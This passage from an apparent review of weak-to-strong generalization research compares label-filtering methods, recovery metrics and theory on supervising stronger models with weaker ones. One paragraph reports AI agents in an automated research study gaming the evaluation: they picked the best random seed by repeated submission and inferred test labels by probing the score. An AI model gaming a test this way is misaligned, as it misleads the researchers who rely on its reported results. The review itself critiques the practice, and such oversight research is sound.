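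A recovery above 100% can also reflect real learning, because a teacher may correctly answer questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, training on correct labels raised the average student's accuracy by 11.2 points. The paper estimates that the gain would be 14.1 points if the student also got right everything its weak teacher got right. This supports Zhou and colleagues' decision to look for labels that only the teacher got right.

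These differences between tasks make the overall recovery figures hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated them from average scores or by averaging the recovery on each task, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose a student gains 4 points on SciQ, where the gap is 3 points, and nothing on SCAN, where the gap is 50. Averaging the two recovery figures gives 67%, but using average scores gives 8%, because the student has gained only 4 of the 53 points available.

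### Two missing comparisons

Zhou and colleagues did not test a student trained on the agreed answers alone. This would take less compute, since it needs no classifier, and in the worked example those answers are more accurate than the ones the classifier keeps. It would also test the argument for diversity. If this student did just as well, the labels that only the teacher got right would add nothing. A worse result would be good evidence that a student benefits from answers it wouldn't have given itself.

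*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) had already selected weak labels by keeping training examples only when the weak and strong models reached the same final answer. The strong model answered from examples in its prompt, before any fine-tuning on the weak labels, so its agreement with the weak model should be less likely to come from imitation.

The other omission is the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used to limit the harm from wrong weak labels. It doesn't require a separate classifier. It doesn't suit free-form written answers, but several of the eight tasks have only a few possible answers.

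Some evidence suggests that the confidence loss would have been a strong competitor. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the 0.5B model from the same Qwen family to teach Meta's Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. The group tried several changes to plain weak training, including other loss functions and methods that use the student's internal activations. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement.

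## Other ways to decide which weak labels to trust

Zhou and colleagues judge weak labels by comparing them with the student's answers. Later methods use other evidence, such as the teacher's internal activations or how consistently it answers. Several of them report much higher recovery than the roughly 50% that Zhou and colleagues reached with their smallest teacher. Most also rely at some stage on correct labels, which a developer supervising a superhuman model might not have.

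### Filters that discard the hard questions

Teachers make most of their mistakes on hard questions, so a filter that removes wrong labels tends to remove hard questions too. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* measured this in mathematics. The teacher answers each question ten times, reasoning step by step, and its most common answer becomes the weak label. The label's confidence is the share of attempts that gave that answer, and the filter keeps labels whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.

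As the threshold rose, the labels became more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Students first improved as the threshold rose, then got worse.

The proposed remedy has two stages. A student first trains on the confident weak labels. It then answers each discarded question several times, and its consistent answers are added to the training data. A fresh copy of the strong model trains on the combined set. The table shows the PGR for the best threshold at each stage.

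| Teacher and student | Test | Plain weak training | Filtered labels | Filtered labels plus restored questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement. Restoring the hard questions added only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because finding the best threshold requires correct answers and because some of the gaps between teacher and ceiling model are small, such as the 5.6 points for the Llama teacher on GSM8K. The DeepSeek student recovered 127% of the gap on a 500-question test, but 107% on a 5,000-question one.

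The second stage resembles the self-bootstrapping that made students worse in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, since a new copy of the strong model learns from an earlier copy's answers. But here those answers only fill gaps in the weak labels, and they must pass a filter, which proved essential. On GSM8K, adding only the Llama student's consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the first-stage threshold. Adding all its answers never helped and lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points. With DeepSeek, a third round of filtered answers added a further 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH.

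The two-stage training that Zhou and colleagues use partly protects against losing hard questions, because the student sees every question during the warm-up, but many of the hard ones have wrong labels. With eight tasks, a filter could also remove most of the examples for a whole capability. The smaller teachers get almost everything wrong on SCAN, so a perfectly accurate filter would leave almost no planning examples for the final phase.

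### When the student already knows the answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) replace a weak label with the strong model's own answer whenever a classifier predicts that the model knows the answer. They train the classifier on the strong model's results on ARC, a set of science exam questions with known answers, treating the model as knowing the answer if it answers correctly.

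On a new task, questions that score above 0.8 get the student's own answer. The rest keep their weak label with a small adjustment:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions

The model's internal representations determine which questions count as similar. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and similar questions average 0.8, the new label is 0.35.

Lang and colleagues tested the method with a 1.8B teacher and a 14B student, both from the first Qwen series. The tasks were SciQ and two reading-comprehension datasets, BoolQ and CosmosQA, all turned into yes-or-no judgements. The figures show performance gap recovered (PGR).

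| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak training | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Classifier trained alongside the student but not used | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

These results seem to conflict with the finding that students get worse when they train on their own answers. One difference is that Zhou and colleagues replaced every weak label, including those on questions the student had got wrong. Another is that the classifier learned from correct answers. A student gains no new information by copying all its own answers, but it does gain some from a reliable signal about which of them are right.

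The test in the third row of the table suggests a further explanation. The student learned to predict what it knew about ARC as a side task, while its weak labels stayed unchanged. The side task alone produced about three-quarters of the full method's gain over plain training on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA, so much of the gain evidently doesn't depend on choosing labels. Lang and colleagues fairly cite this test as evidence that selection matters, because the full method did better still. On BoolQ, one of the alternative loss functions they tested also reached 40% with no classifier.

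The classifier also works much better on some tasks than on others. Lang and colleagues measured how well it ranks questions the student knows above those it doesn't, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. After training on ARC, it scored 89 on SciQ and 79 on BoolQ, but 48 on GSM8K. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached only 69. In a mixture of tasks like the one Zhou and colleagues used, the ARC classifier would be no help in choosing among the mathematics labels.

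### Reading the teacher's activations

A teacher's activations may contain signs that an answer is wrong even when the answer looks confident. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses these activations to filter labels. A small neural network, the trust function, takes the teacher's last-layer activations from when it produces the final piece of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains on the labels with the highest estimates.

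The trust function learns from questions whose correct answers are known. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice dataset, and then applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets without further training. The table gives average results for a Qwen3 teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher scored 52.6%.

| Training data for the 4B student | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR from the same scores |
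|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0% | 69% |
| Random weak labels | 78.5% | 76% | 93% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agree | 77.2% | 61% | 88% |
| Labels chosen by off-the-shelf reward models | 77.0% | 58% | 87% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.0% | 93% | 98% |
| Correct labels | 80.6% | 100% | 100% |

Recovery here differs from PGR because it starts from the untrained student's score and not the teacher's:

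recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on correct labels − untrained student)

This is the stricter measure here. The 4B model beats the teacher by almost 20 points before any training, which already gives it a PGR of 69%. The 93% is therefore not comparable with the PGR figures that Zhou and colleagues report.

The poor result for reward models is little evidence about the classifier that Zhou and colleagues built, because that classifier trains on the same questions it has to filter, whereas off-the-shelf reward models and verifiers learned to judge responses in general. A specialised reward model can also do well. On competition mathematics, one with 72 billion parameters scored 23.3% against the trust function's 22.0% in one pairing, and 27.5% against 27.9% in another.

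Keeping only the labels on which two weak teachers agreed was worse than picking labels at random for the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen students, although it helped the other five students in the experiment. Agreement between two teachers is different from agreement between a teacher and its student, but selecting labels by either can preserve shared mistakes and favour easy questions.

The trust function also favours easy questions. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 57% of the problems it kept when a 1.7B teacher supplied the labels came from the easiest band, which made up 12% of the pool. Yet a 4B student trained on them scored 22.0% on competition problems, close to the 22.9% it reached with correct labels. An easier training set evidently doesn't always hurt the student. This student learned by reinforcement learning, so it wrote its own solutions and needed the teacher only for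 final answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed correct labels not only to train the filter but also to decide how many of the teacher's labels to keep. On the multiple-choice tasks, they kept as many as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000. They suggest using a small labelled sample for this instead. The filter also has to be used on the same format it was trained on. A filter trained on MMLU scored 0.92 at ranking right answers above wrong ones on other multiple-choice datasets, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A filter trained on chess puzzles scored only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

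### A chain of students

A student that outperforms its teacher could then teach a larger model. Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models helped in chess, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined this idea with their filter. Starting with the 0.6B model, they trained progressively larger Qwen3 students, each on selected labels from the previous model. The final 14B student gave these results on chess puzzles.

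| How the 14B student learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the 0.6B teacher | 38.1% |
| Random labels through the chain | 39.1% |
| Correct labels | 40.0% |
| Filtered labels from the 0.6B teacher | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels from an 8B teacher outside the chain | 46.1% |
| Filtered labels through the chain | 48.2% |

Each new student in the chain is larger than its teacher, and a filter removes most of the wrong labels at each step. Neither was true when self-bootstrapping failed. Without the filter, the chain added only 1 point.

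Filtered weak labels beat the same number of correct labels mostly because the two sets covered different puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the 14B student on the official solutions to the puzzles that the filter had chosen for the 0.6B teacher, it scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels. The difficulty of the chosen puzzles doesn't explain this score, because randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%.

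The chess filter learned from labelled puzzles from the same collection as the unlabelled ones. A developer with those labels could train the student on them directly. The experiment is good evidence that gains can build up along a chain, but it doesn't show that they would when nobody can label the target task.

### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the whole problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They had to train a 4B Qwen model to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, using labels from a 0.5B model. Preference data had been the hardest case for Burns and colleagues.

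Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, compares each weak label with a signal from the strong model's activations, then favours the labels that match the signal during training. The signal comes from the strong model before it has trained on any weak labels, so imitation can't explain the agreement, as it could in the approach of Zhou and colleagues. The method also averages 16 models and includes another round of optimisation, so it's unclear how much of the 0.93 comes from agreement.

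The scores should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose.

Tests on other tasks are more informative. The agents' best method also worked for checking mathematics and code, with some retuning. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much worse there. Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to test, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the base model's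 preferences poorly, and they had not yet tried richer ways of asking for them.

A simpler method from the agents trains on the selected labels first, whereas Zhou and colleagues train on them last. The student makes two passes over the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then three passes over all the labels at half the learning rate. This order is meant to establish reliable patterns early and then make only small changes in response to noisier data. The method gave a PGR of 0.68.

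The two results don't show which order is better, because they come from different tasks, models and ways of selecting labels. A fair test would train on the same labels in both orders for the same number of steps. Both schedules eventually use every weak label, which fits the evidence that strict filtering throws away useful questions.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Most of these filters try to find the most accurate labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that a more accurate supervisor isn't always a better teacher. Their analysis covers linear students, which can represent only certain patterns. Such a student absorbs the part of a supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. In the main case they study, with squared error:

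student's error = error after training on correct labels + absorbed part of the supervisor's error

In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. These numbers would follow if the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error were the sum of two parts, 4 and 1. A student that learned only the smaller part would have an error of 3, and one that learned only the larger part would have an error of 6. Burns and colleagues similarly found that equally accurate sets of labels produced very different students.

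Unlabelled data is not always enough to identify the better supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same questions, the same two supervisors and the same answers from supervisors and students. Only the correct answers differ. In one world, the student has an error of 4.25 if it learns from the first supervisor and 8.25 if it learns from the second. In the other, the errors are swapped. A procedure that uses only the questions and those answers cannot tell the worlds apart, so any fixed choice of supervisor is wrong in one of them.

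Having some correct labels resolves the problem of which weak labels to trust. The number needed depends on how noisy these labels are and how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. It may be small when there are only a few supervisors.

The theory concerns how much weight to give each supervisor as a whole, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data. It doesn't directly cover fine-tuned language models or the selection of individual labels, but its basic argument still applies. If two different sets of correct answers are compatible with the same questions, weak labels and student answers, a filter that uses only this information will keep the same labels in both cases. It can work well only if its assumptions about the models' errors happen to be true.

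Zhou and colleagues assume that agreed answers are more often right. They had the correct answers, so they could confirm that their filter improved the labels. A developer could do the same by setting aside some of the labelled data used to train the teachers. For a task that nobody can label, the developer could only test the filter on easier tasks, and the result may not carry over, because filters that worked on one kind of question have failed on another.
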